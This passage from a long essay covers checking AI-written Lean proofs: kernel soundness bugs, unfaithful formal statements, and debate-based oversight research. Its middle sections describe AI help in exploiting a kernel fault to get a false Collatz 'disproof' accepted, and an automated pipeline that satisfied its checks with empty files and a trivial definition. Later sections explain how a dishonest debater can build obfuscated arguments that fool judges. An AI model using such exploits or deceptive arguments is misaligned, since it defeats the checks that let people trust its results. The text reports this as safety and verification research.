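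Anthropic ran these checks itself. The code is public, so others can repeat the checks, although a clean build takes nearly six hours even on a very powerful machine. Buzzard's build is good evidence that the code is complete, but compiling the code does not check it with a second kernel.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three weeks before Claude finished, a false proof passed both kernels. The Collatz conjecture, which is unsolved, says that you will always reach 1 if you start from a positive whole number and keep applying one rule: halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

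On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that contained no `sorry`. He produced it with help from AI, deliberately exploiting a fault in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in a post on the forum Tildes, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers classed the fault as a soundness bug, meaning one that lets a checker accept a false theorem.

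The fault concerned inductive types, which an author defines by listing the ways to build their members. Some of these definitions are nested. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. ammkrn's *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel handles nested definitions by temporarily rewriting them in another form. In unusual cases, part of the definition disappeared during the rewriting, before the kernel had checked it. Lean's ordinary interface does check that part, so an honest author would have been very unlikely to encounter the fault.

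Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. Within an hour, the developers posted a fix that made the kernel check the part it had missed. A new version of Lean came out the same day. Nothing was wrong with the logic that the kernel is supposed to implement.

Comparator replays proofs through the official kernel, so it would not have helped without a second one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that nanoda did not have this bug. But the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that Jeremy Chen had already reported and the project had fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

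People noticed that something was wrong with the disproof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed it could find the cheat, and so could Claude. The post predicts that a false proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny within a year, though another participant disputes this. The disproof was easy to suspect because it was unexpected and the conjecture was famous. A false step inside a 13-million-line proof of a theorem that everyone already believes would attract much less attention.

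### One kernel behind every lemma

A small kernel lets a project examine one program instead of vetting thousands of contributors, but it also concentrates the risk in that program. An error missed by a referee affects one lemma and anything that relies on it, whereas if the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, a contributor can use it to "prove" any node in any project that uses the same kernel. The composition rule doesn't protect against this, because it only works if every accepted proof is valid.

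Theorems that a faulty kernel has accepted can still be true. The fault matters only for proofs that use it, and people can find those by replaying old proofs through a repaired kernel.

A second kernel helps if it has different bugs from the first. Suppose each of two kernels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting some false proof. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million, but if one kernel is a translation of the other, the chance stays close to 1 in 1,000. The Collatz bug also affected the kernel described in *Lean4Lean*, even though it is written in a different programming language, because its treatment of inductive types was copied from the official kernel.

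*Lean4Lean* gives a good argument for independent kernels. Soundness bugs tend to be in places the developer never thought to test, so more tests by the same developer may not find them. Someone who writes a kernel from scratch may think of the case the first developer missed.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Several bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the summer of 2026 support this, but one does not:

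| Fixed in 2026 | What went wrong | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 | The kernel skipped a check on some nested definitions | Yes, but an older version had a separate bug that let the Collatz disproof through |
| August 21 | The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were statements | No, it accepted the false proof too |
| August 21 | The kernel's answer could depend on the order of earlier comparisons | Yes |
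| August 21 | Software that the official kernel runs on could corrupt its memory | Yes, nanoda does not use that software |

The August entries come from The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Lean's developers believe that *Lean4Lean*'s kernel lacks the bug that nanoda shared, so a third kernel would probably have helped there. The odds for two kernels are also too optimistic against an attacker, who can search for a proof that both accept. Kumar's disproof combined two unrelated bugs.

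AI systems are now good at this kind of search. Patrick Hulin used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports as fixed on July 22. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find the bug about the order of comparisons and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then produced two false proofs from it. These discoveries made Lean safer because the people involved reported them, but they also suggest that more faults remain. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs.

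Anthropic first rechecked Claude's proof on August 18 and 19, before the fixes of August 21. Its report mentions a move to Lean 4.33 but does not state which kernel release did the final replay. The agents are very unlikely to have used one of these bugs by accident, because the known false proofs needed carefully constructed input. Replaying the proof through the repaired kernels would still be worthwhile and need no new mathematics.

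Lean's developers have also made the kernel stricter. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, several of which add checks without fixing any known soundness bug. The Lean FRO plans to include comparator with Lean by February 2027, along with a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that rechecks a project with every kernel that comes with Lean. Other people are writing kernels too. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one, written from scratch, that checks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

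Volunteers have already run their own checkers on OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof's hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean passed. Mathematicians are still arguing about whether the proof answers the original question.

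## Whether the formal statements mean what was intended

Two independent kernels can both accept a proof of the wrong theorem, because a kernel checks a proof against the statement written in Lean, not against the sentence the author was trying to translate. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to formalize the fact that there are infinitely many odd numbers and instead formalizes the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Lean accepts the result because it is a correct theorem.

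A formal statement is faithful if it matches the mathematical claim its author wanted to express. According to Lean's manual, a successful check is meaningful only if you believe the two match. Lean cannot check that they do, because the original claim is in ordinary language or in somebody's head.

### Faults that a reader can miss

A theorem is empty, or vacuous, if nothing satisfies its assumptions:

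```lean
theorem empty_statement (n : ℕ) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

The conclusion is absurd, but the theorem applies to no number, because none is both below 3 and above 5. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, finds the contradiction between the assumptions, and Lean accepts the proof.

In real projects the contradiction is harder to see. *Fyan* (2026) reports one from a textbook exercise about two rearrangements of a set, σ and τ. The exercise assumes that they never move the same element and that they cancel out when done one after the other. The Lean version replaced the first assumption with the requirement that exactly one of them moves each element. If τ moves a to b, then σ has to bring b back to a, but σ leaves a where it is, so it can't also send b there. No rearrangements of a nonempty set can meet both conditions, so the theorem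 is vacuous.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing tool that looks for contradictory assumptions by replacing a theorem's conclusion with `False`. If Lean can still prove the theorem, its assumptions contradict each other.

A missing boundary case can make a statement false. If n is not prime, then n divides (n − 1)!, except when n is 4. For example, 6 divides 5!, which is 120. A natural translation is:

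```lean
theorem dvd_factorial (n : ℕ) (hp : ¬ n.Prime) (h4 : n ≠ 4) :
    n ∣ (n - 1).factorial := by
  sorry
```

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 0 − 1 is 0. For n = 0, the theorem therefore becomes "0 divides 0!", which is false because 0! is 1. The author should have assumed that n is positive. Che and colleagues' tool found two formalizations of this exercise that fail at 0, although a human annotator had labelled both as faithful.

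Division by zero causes trouble because Mathlib gives it a value:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

On paper, no real number has a reciprocal of 0. Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so the statement that some real number has a reciprocal of 0 is true there. This convention doesn't lead to a contradiction, since the usual rules for cancelling fractions still require a nonzero denominator, but it changes what some statements mean. Whole-number division can cause a similar problem. Yanahama and Sannai point out that if you write 3/2 without giving a type, Lean treats it as division of natural numbers, which rounds down, so 3/2 = 1 is provable.

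The last fault is a definition that nothing satisfies. A prime is a number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Here someone has forgotten "and itself":

```lean
def MyPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 1 < p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1

theorem my_primes_are_odd (p : ℕ) (h : MyPrime p) : p % 2 = 1 := by
  have h1 : p = 1 := h.2 p (dvd_refl p)
  have h2 : 1 < p := h.1
  omega
```

Every number divides itself, so no number above 1 meets this definition, and Lean accepts a proof that all "primes" are odd. A good precaution is to prove something that should be true of a new definition. Trying to prove `MyPrime 2`, for example, would soon reveal the mistake.

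A definition can also have no content. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline whose first five outputs were empty files, which compile without errors. After its developers required each file to contain something substantive, the pipeline produced `def CongruentNumber := True`, although a congruent number is the area of a right triangle with three rational sides. After they ruled that out, it produced a correct definition but omitted the theorem.

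People trying to prove the factorial statement will at least get stuck. A faulty statement that can be proved is more dangerous, because no failed proof alerts anyone to the error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the extreme value theorem. In a simple form, the theorem states that a continuous function f on a closed interval reaches a maximum, meaning that there is some x where f(x) is at least f(y) for every y. If the order is swapped, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where f(x) is at least f(y), which is trivial because x can equal y.

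Mechanical tests find few of these faults. Che and colleagues tried their tool on 1,527 statements, most of which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47, and the labels disagreed with it only on the two factorial statements. A looser test that also flagged unnecessary assumptions still found only about 8 percent of the unfaithful statements, and the rest were true and consistent but did not express the intended claim.

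Some errors come from the original problem rather than its translation into Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which classifies the errors found in a collection of open problems written in Lean, attributes only 9 of them, about 3 percent, to misunderstood syntax. Its other categories include conventions that experts leave unstated, and problems that changed as mathematicians copied them from one paper to another, so that even an accurate translation would state the wrong problem.

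### Which errors matter

In the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, suppose whoever wrote `two_dvd_pair` meant to write (k − 1)k but wrote k(k + 1). The product is still even, so the lemma has a proof. The person assembling the parts can use it with k = n − 1, or ask for a different lemma. If the assembly passes and all the lemmas have proofs, 6 divides n³ − n, even though one lemma wasn't the one in the plan.

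An empty lemma is harmless for a similar reason. To use `empty_statement`, you would have to supply a number and prove that it is both below 3 and above 5, which is impossible unless your assumptions are already contradictory.

A wrong definition in the final theorem is much worse. If a project wants a theorem about primes but states it using `MyPrime`, a faulty definition of a prime, every lemma can be correct and every kernel can accept the proof without the intended theorem having been proved. Comparator won't catch the error, because it checks the proof against the requested theorem, which contains the faulty definition.

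Chen and colleagues warn that an error in a statement carries over to every proof that depends on it. This is true of a false lemma that is still unproved, such as `gotsman_linial`, which lacked a boundary condition in their Sensitivity Conjecture project.

Another agent could disprove that lemma without knowing what its author had meant, because it was false as written. If the error had made the lemma weaker but still true, the agents would have noticed only if it was too weak for the larger proof. The lemma could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem in either case.

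A badly stated lemma can do harm when people later use it outside the project. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that someone might cite a trivial fact as a deep theorem. A formal proof that cites such a lemma is safe, because the kernel uses the lemma's actual statement, but a mathematician who relies on its name or description could be misled.

### Finding what people have to read

A theorem's audit surface is the definitions and statements that a person must still read before trusting the result. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, finds it by dropping every declaration that the result depends on only through the proof of a theorem, but it always keeps the project's axioms.

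One version of the prime number theorem, together with everything it depends on in its project, comes to 309 declarations. Lean Atlas leaves only the theorem itself to check, because its statement uses nothing beyond Lean's standard library and Mathlib. For the main theorem of the Brownian motion project, 14 of 227 declarations remain. The reduction is smaller in Buzzard's project on Fermat's Last Theorem, averaging about 60 percent for six important theorems. The project's version of Wiles's theorem states only that the Galois representation built from a counterexample is not irreducible. For that theorem, 16 of 25 declarations remain, and many of them are definitions that the statement needs.

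Yanahama and Sannai did not measure how much reading time this saves. `reciprocal_zero` and `dvd_factorial` use no definitions outside Lean and Mathlib, so Lean Atlas would reduce the audit surface of each to the theorem alone. A reader who doesn't know Mathlib's conventions could still misunderstand either theorem.

Before the agents start work on a Prove2Me mission, people settle the statements that need an audit. The captain's agent drafts the goal, the definitions and the milestones, but the captain has to confirm each statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens. The agents' own lemmas need no audit, because they cannot change what the goal means. This process relies on the captain reading carefully, since clicking to confirm a statement doesn't show that the captain has read it.

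A review can also go out of date when someone edits a definition. Che and colleagues' tool stores each decision with a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition in the project that it depends on, and sends the decision back to the reviewer if any of these change. They tested it on 229 pairs of successive revisions to Mathlib files, treating every theorem as already reviewed. The tool sent back 118 of the 12,898 reviews. In 78 of these, the text of the theorem had not changed, so anyone comparing only the statements would have missed them.

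### Translating the Lean back

Many mathematicians can't read Lean well enough to audit even a short list of statements. Prove2Me therefore has a separate AI agent translate a Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics, without seeing the paper or book they came from. The human auditor then compares this translation with the original.

Chen and colleagues show a read-back from a project on an Erdős problem. The statement is that n! is a product of distinct whole numbers from n + 1 to M exactly when M!/(n!)² is also such a product. For example, when n = 3 and M = 6, the available numbers are 4, 5 and 6. Here 3! = 6 and 6!/(3!)² = 20 = 4 × 5, so both are such products. According to the read-back, the Lean version does not require the two sets of numbers to be related, allows n = 0, and counts an empty product as 1. The auditor then has to decide whether these details match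 the original statement.

The translating agent can make mistakes too. If it introduces a difference that isn't in the Lean, the auditor loses some time investigating. Accidentally correcting an error in the statement is much worse. An agent that sees `MyPrime` might write "p is prime" without unfolding the definition. The auditor would then find a perfect match even if the definition is wrong, and no later check would find the mistake, because every proof would still pass. Hiding the source from the agent makes this less likely, but names and comments in the code can still reveal what the author intended.

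Chen and colleagues do not report how often their read-backs are wrong, but other work suggests that AI reviewers make several kinds of mistake. In *Fyan*, an AI audit missed 46 unfaithful statements. Each time, the model had recorded the difference from the source but classified it as an acceptable conversion, so a person reading its notes might have caught the problem.

Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, withheld the surrounding text, which left some statements impossible to judge. Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, recognised that they were impossible to judge in only 28.2 percent of cases.

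A model's verdict can also depend on how the question is asked. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), two models reviewed 225 suspicious statements and both called 17 of them faithful. When the researchers objected that each problem should have a single answer but Lean had accepted two, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The objection was reasonable, so the new verdicts may well be right, but if so, both models were initially wrong about all 17 statements.

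Some projects also use a model to compare the translation with the source. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) has the model check whether the translated statement implies the original and whether the original implies the translation. A translation that doesn't imply the original normally fails. One that implies the original but isn't implied by it is stronger than the textbook's version and still acceptable. The model has to interpret "implies" sensibly, because in formal logic any two true statements imply each other.

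*M2F* (2026) treats a human audit as the only real safeguard, because a reviewing model can share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the statement.

### How often statements are unfaithful

Chen and colleagues argue for human auditing by citing a finding that only about 43 percent of proved statements were faithful. The figure comes from *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which tested a fairly weak system on 378 short-answer problems from the standard MATH-500 collection. One small language model proposed answers, and another wrote Lean statements to certify them. Lean's automatic tactics proved 314 of these statements.

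Many of the proved statements had little to do with the problem. For a problem with the answer 129, one proved statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. For another, whose answer is 16√3, the statement proved in support of the wrong answer 16 was that 16 = 16. The model's instructions explicitly forbade identities like this.

A program sorted the proved statements into groups. About 40 percent were true arithmetic statements, 33 percent were true statements of other kinds, such as claims that a number exists, and 23 percent were trivial identities. One annotator then read a sample of 45 examples. All six true arithmetic statements in the sample were faithful, but none of the six true statements of other kinds were. Bourigault and colleagues weighted these results by the size of each group to estimate that 43 percent of the proved statements were faithful.

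The estimate therefore depends heavily on twelve statements. If only 60 percent of the arithmetic group were faithful, all six statements in a sample would still be faithful about one time in twenty. The automatic tactics also favour trivial statements, since those are the easiest to prove.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had stronger models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without asking for proofs. An agent using GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent of the 227. Human reviewers examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed with the judges, and a majority of reviewers found 54 unfaithful.

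Access to Lean's error messages increased the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but the share that the judges accepted rose by only 27 points. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can lose the intended meaning.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 83 percent of first-attempt translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Other AI reviews found that only 4 of their 54 rejected statements were real translation errors. These results could be too optimistic, because nobody reviewed the accepted statements and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. *FormalEvolve* (2026) manually checked statements that an AI judge had accepted and found that only 42 or 43 out of 50 were faithful, depending on the method that produced them.

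Human reviewers are also fallible. One translation in Zhang and colleagues' test stated that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The AI system had omitted the requirement that the matrices be invertible. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. Three reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

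As translations improve, false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's rejections. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of unfaithful statements and wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones. A person would then have to read 108 statements to find the 9 unfaithful ones, and the judge would still miss one.

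## Checking an argument in parts when its steps are judged

No mechanical proof can settle whether a Lean statement is faithful, so a person or a model has to judge it and may get it wrong. A formalization needs only a few of these judged steps, but in most other arguments nearly every step is judged.

Formal proof can do without judgement in the rest of the argument because it meets four conditions:

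- Each part states exactly what it assumes and what it delivers.
- The check gives a decisive answer, so a part that passes is correct.
- All the premises are listed, and nothing outside the list can change the result.
- A composition rule carries correctness from the parts to the whole.

In the lemma `six_dvd_of_both`, for example, the assumption is that 2 and 3 divide m, and the conclusion is that 6 divides m. Once Lean has accepted the proof, nothing anyone later learns about m can make the lemma false.

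In an everyday argument, someone might say that the shop must be closed because it is Sunday and the lights are off. "Closed" could mean closed today or for good. Two people looking through the window might disagree about whether the lights are off. Nobody has mentioned that the shop opens on Sundays in December. If each premise is only likely, the conclusion may be much less likely than any of them.

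### How small errors add up

Suppose an argument needs all of its n steps, and each step has a chance of at most e of being wrong despite passing its check. The chance that at least one step is wrong is then at most ne, whether or not the errors are independent. This limit is 20 percent for 20 steps at 1 percent each, but 100 percent for 1,000 steps at 0.1 percent each, which guarantees nothing.

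If an argument has n steps and each has an independent chance e of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1 percent chance of error, that is about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one error is about 63 percent.

Sometimes the total chance of error is ne, the number of claims times the chance of error in each. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9 percent sure of each ticket that it will lose. A judge who accepts any claim that is more than 99 percent likely will accept all 1,000 claims. Together they imply that no ticket wins, which is false.

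An argument with a wrong step can still have a true conclusion. Fermat's Last Theorem was true during the year when Wiles's proof had a gap, but the proof did not yet establish it.

If judges instead of a kernel had checked the proof by Claude, which has about 29,500 theorems, e could be at most 0.05/29,500, or about 1.7 in a million, for this bound to keep the total within 5 percent. AI judges have been far less reliable than that when deciding whether Lean statements are faithful.

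More judges can help, as a second kernel does, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose 1 step in 100 is faulty and a judge misses 1 faulty step in 10, so e is 1 in 1,000. Four independent judges would reduce e to 1 in a million, which is low enough for 29,500 steps.

But judges who learned from the same textbooks, or models trained on the same data, tend to miss the same errors. If 1 in 50 faulty steps looks right to every judge, adding more judges can't bring e below 1 in 5,000. An argument with 29,500 steps would then contain about six errors that every judge misses.

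With a kernel, the risk doesn't grow this way with each extra step, because all 29,500 checks are right unless a proof triggers a fault in the kernel.

### When a step depends on what the judge can't see

Suppose the lawn is wet and it hasn't rained. These facts together suggest the sprinkler was on. But someone who knows only that the lawn is wet might guess rain, and someone who knows only that it hasn't rained has no reason to think the sprinkler was on. If you asked each of them whether their fact supported the conclusion, both could reasonably say no.

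It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers report that a bridge has closed, each report is good evidence on its own, but the second adds almost nothing if both copied the same press release. Only someone who sees both reports can notice the copying.

The proof about n³ − n avoids these problems because a single step takes both divisibility facts as inputs. In an informal argument, you can likewise show one judge all the premises of a step. But this makes the steps larger, and whoever divides up the argument has to know which premises belong together.

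In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano dealt with similar problems in experiments on debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge. The debaters were people arguing about physics questions. They broke their answers into claims, then broke one of those into smaller claims, and so on until they reached one the judge could decide.

A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. The opponent had to choose one claim to attack, and none was false. Barnes and Christiano therefore included in every round a question about which answer the claims supported, so the opponent could challenge the inference from the claims to the answer.

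An honest debater may also know that two claims, A and B, can't both be true, but not know which one is false. Giving each a probability of 50 percent loses this information, since two unrelated claims with those probabilities would both be true a quarter of the time. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that A is 50 percent likely and that B has no chance of being true if A is true.

New information can also overturn a conclusion without making its premises false. For example, a thermometer reads 39 °C, so you conclude that the patient has a fever. Then you learn that the thermometer had been lying on a radiator. Your premise about the reading is still true, but the conclusion no longer follows. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible.

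If a theorem follows from some assumptions, it still follows when you add more, so a stranger can prove `two_dvd_pair` without reading the rest of the project. But a judge who sees only the thermometer reading could be careful and still approve the wrong conclusion. You could add "the thermometer was not near a heater" to the premises, but then you would also need to add that it was working, that the nurse used it on the right patient, and so on without end.

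### Splitting up a proof without a machine

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, proposed in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that mathematicians should write proofs as numbered steps even if no machine will check them. Each step has its own proof, which is either a short explanation or another list of steps one level down. The proof about n³ − n could look like this:

```text
Theorem. For every integer n, 6 divides n³ − n.
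1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
   Proof: Multiply out the right-hand side.
2. 2 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1).
   2.1. n − 1 or n is even.
        Proof: They are consecutive integers.
   2.2. Q.E.D.
        Proof: By 2.1, the product has an even factor.
3. 3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1).
   Proof: One of three consecutive integers is a multiple of 3.
4. Q.E.D.
   Proof: By 1, 2 and 3, since an integer divisible by both
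   2 and 3 is a multiple of 6.
```

Readers who find step 2 obvious can skip the lines below it. Lamport advises authors to keep dividing steps until the lowest ones are obvious, and then go down one more level.

He recalls a half-page textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which states that if you can pair each of two sets with part of the other, you can pair the two sets completely. While expanding the proof for a class, he wrote five pages before he realised the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he reread it and could find nothing wrong. When he began rewriting it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes.

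That is only one anecdote, but it makes sense that having to give a reason for each step would expose a gap that is easy to miss in a fluent paragraph. A structured proof can have clear parts, listed premises and the same composition rule as a Lean proof, but it lacks the decisive check because a person still has to judge the lowest steps.

A verifier can check a formal proof without reading every step. According to the PCP theorem, proved in 1992, you can rewrite any formal proof as a longer "probabilistically checkable" one. The verifier then reads only a few randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes, while a supposed proof of a false statement fails at least half the time, so 20 independent checks reduce the risk of accepting it to about one in a million. This works because the rewriting spreads any error throughout the text. The method requires exact rules for what counts as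 a correct step, and nobody has such rules for judging a film review or an economic forecast. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, doubt that related methods could work for human judgement, because you would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument when each judgement covers only one step. This approach, called factored cognition, splits a thinking task among people who each have very little context.

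An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges saw only a single step and estimated how likely its claim was, given the evidence. The original claim passed only if every step passed.

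Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 of them for true claims. The arguments had about four steps on average. When judges saw a claim without evidence, they did no better than chance. When they judged the full arguments, 11 claims passed, and 10 of those were true, but the other 14 true claims failed.

Even this result looks better than it should, because Ought chose the passing mark afterwards to fit the data. With a different mark, only 60 percent of the claims that passed were true, and half of the true claims failed. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50 percent even for false claims.

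Ought examined nine false claims that passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could only quote from the review, and no quotation could show that the link between the politics and the excitement was missing. In Lean, that link would have remained an unproved goal.

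Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quoted evidence referred to them as "kids" and "brats", which could mean teenagers or immature adults. Other parts of the review showed that they were older and that one was a college graduate, but these details were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. As with the thermometer, the evidence was accurate, but the judges couldn't see what undermined the claim.

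### Grading the steps of a solution

Steps in a mathematics problem are easier to judge right or wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a language model. They used the labels to train a second model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these estimates to score a whole solution. The product is the formula (1 − e)ⁿ with a different error rate e for each step.

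The researchers then used the scores to choose one of many attempted solutions to each of 500 problems. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent when the grading model had learned only from final answers.

A solution can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find the first error in each of 3,400 solutions, or recognize that there was none. Human experts had marked the errors. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. Both models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

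*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a system that grades complete proofs. One model lists the faults in a proof and gives it a mark, and another checks that the faults are real. The second check is useful because the first model can correctly give a bad proof a low mark while citing faults that don't exist. With a lot of computing power, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates.

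These graders examine solutions short enough to read in full, but someone who wants to hide a mistake can write an argument too long for that.

### A flaw that nobody can find

In their experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew which step was at fault. They called this an obfuscated argument, and they couldn't fix the problem by changing the rules.

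They illustrate the problem with prime factors, and a small example shows how it works. Every whole number above 1 that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root. To argue falsely that 8,051 is prime, you could split the numbers from 2 to 89 into four ranges and claim that each contains no factor. Three of your claims would be true, but the claim about 68 to 89 would be false, because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

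Your opponent can easily find the 83. If the number had several hundred digits, finding a factor might be practically impossible, but your opponent could still know that the number wasn't prime. For instance, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without revealing its factors. Your opponent could therefore be sure that one of your claims was false without knowing which.

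Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge might notice how strange the argument looks. They were more concerned about the physics questions, including one about icebergs, where a dishonest argument could look just like an honest one.

You can construct an obfuscated argument for any false claim F by choosing a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claiming both A and A → F (A implies F). Because F is false, A → F is false exactly when A is true, so exactly one of the two claims is false.

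You can then defend any claim P by choosing another uncertain statement B and claiming both B → P and (B → P) → P. Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. You can split each of these claims the same way, doubling the number of claims each round, and if P is false, there will still be exactly one false claim. After ten rounds, counting the first, there are 1,024 claims. Each is about 99.9 percent likely to be true, as in the lottery, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly approve it.

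Judges can't reject every argument like this, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake without saying where. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics in which less than half the argument took about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Experts may also know an answer from experience without having a short argument that a layperson could check.

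Obfuscation doesn't work against Lean because the kernel checks every step. A contributor who tried to prove that 8,051 is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges would have to prove the claim for each range, and one of those proofs would fail. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such a check, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless it has many flaws.

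### Estimating where the mistake might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the problem. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a human judges the last one reached.

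The prover earns a larger reward for identifying a larger error in the estimates. Suppose it falsely claims that a huge number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. If neither side knows which one, the estimator can give each "no factor here" claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits the range it chose into ten again, the estimator can answer 99 percent for each part and be off by 1 point. So the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

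Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a positive reward against any estimator if the argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward without using vastly more computing power.

The second result has two practical limitations. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also uses the true answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find one.

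An honest prover can succeed only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. If an argument needs all n of its steps, ρ equals n, so the bound is again nε.

Other arguments are much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 60 studies support it, and the prover says that 40 do. The claim is false only if at least 10 of those 40 don't support it, so ρ is 4. If the prover said that only 31 did, a single mistake could overturn the claim, and ρ would be 31.

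The method can reject a correct but unstable argument because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when people have to judge the steps, since an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims should make us suspicious.

An earlier version of their own argument defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for not accepting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

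### How many steps somebody has to check

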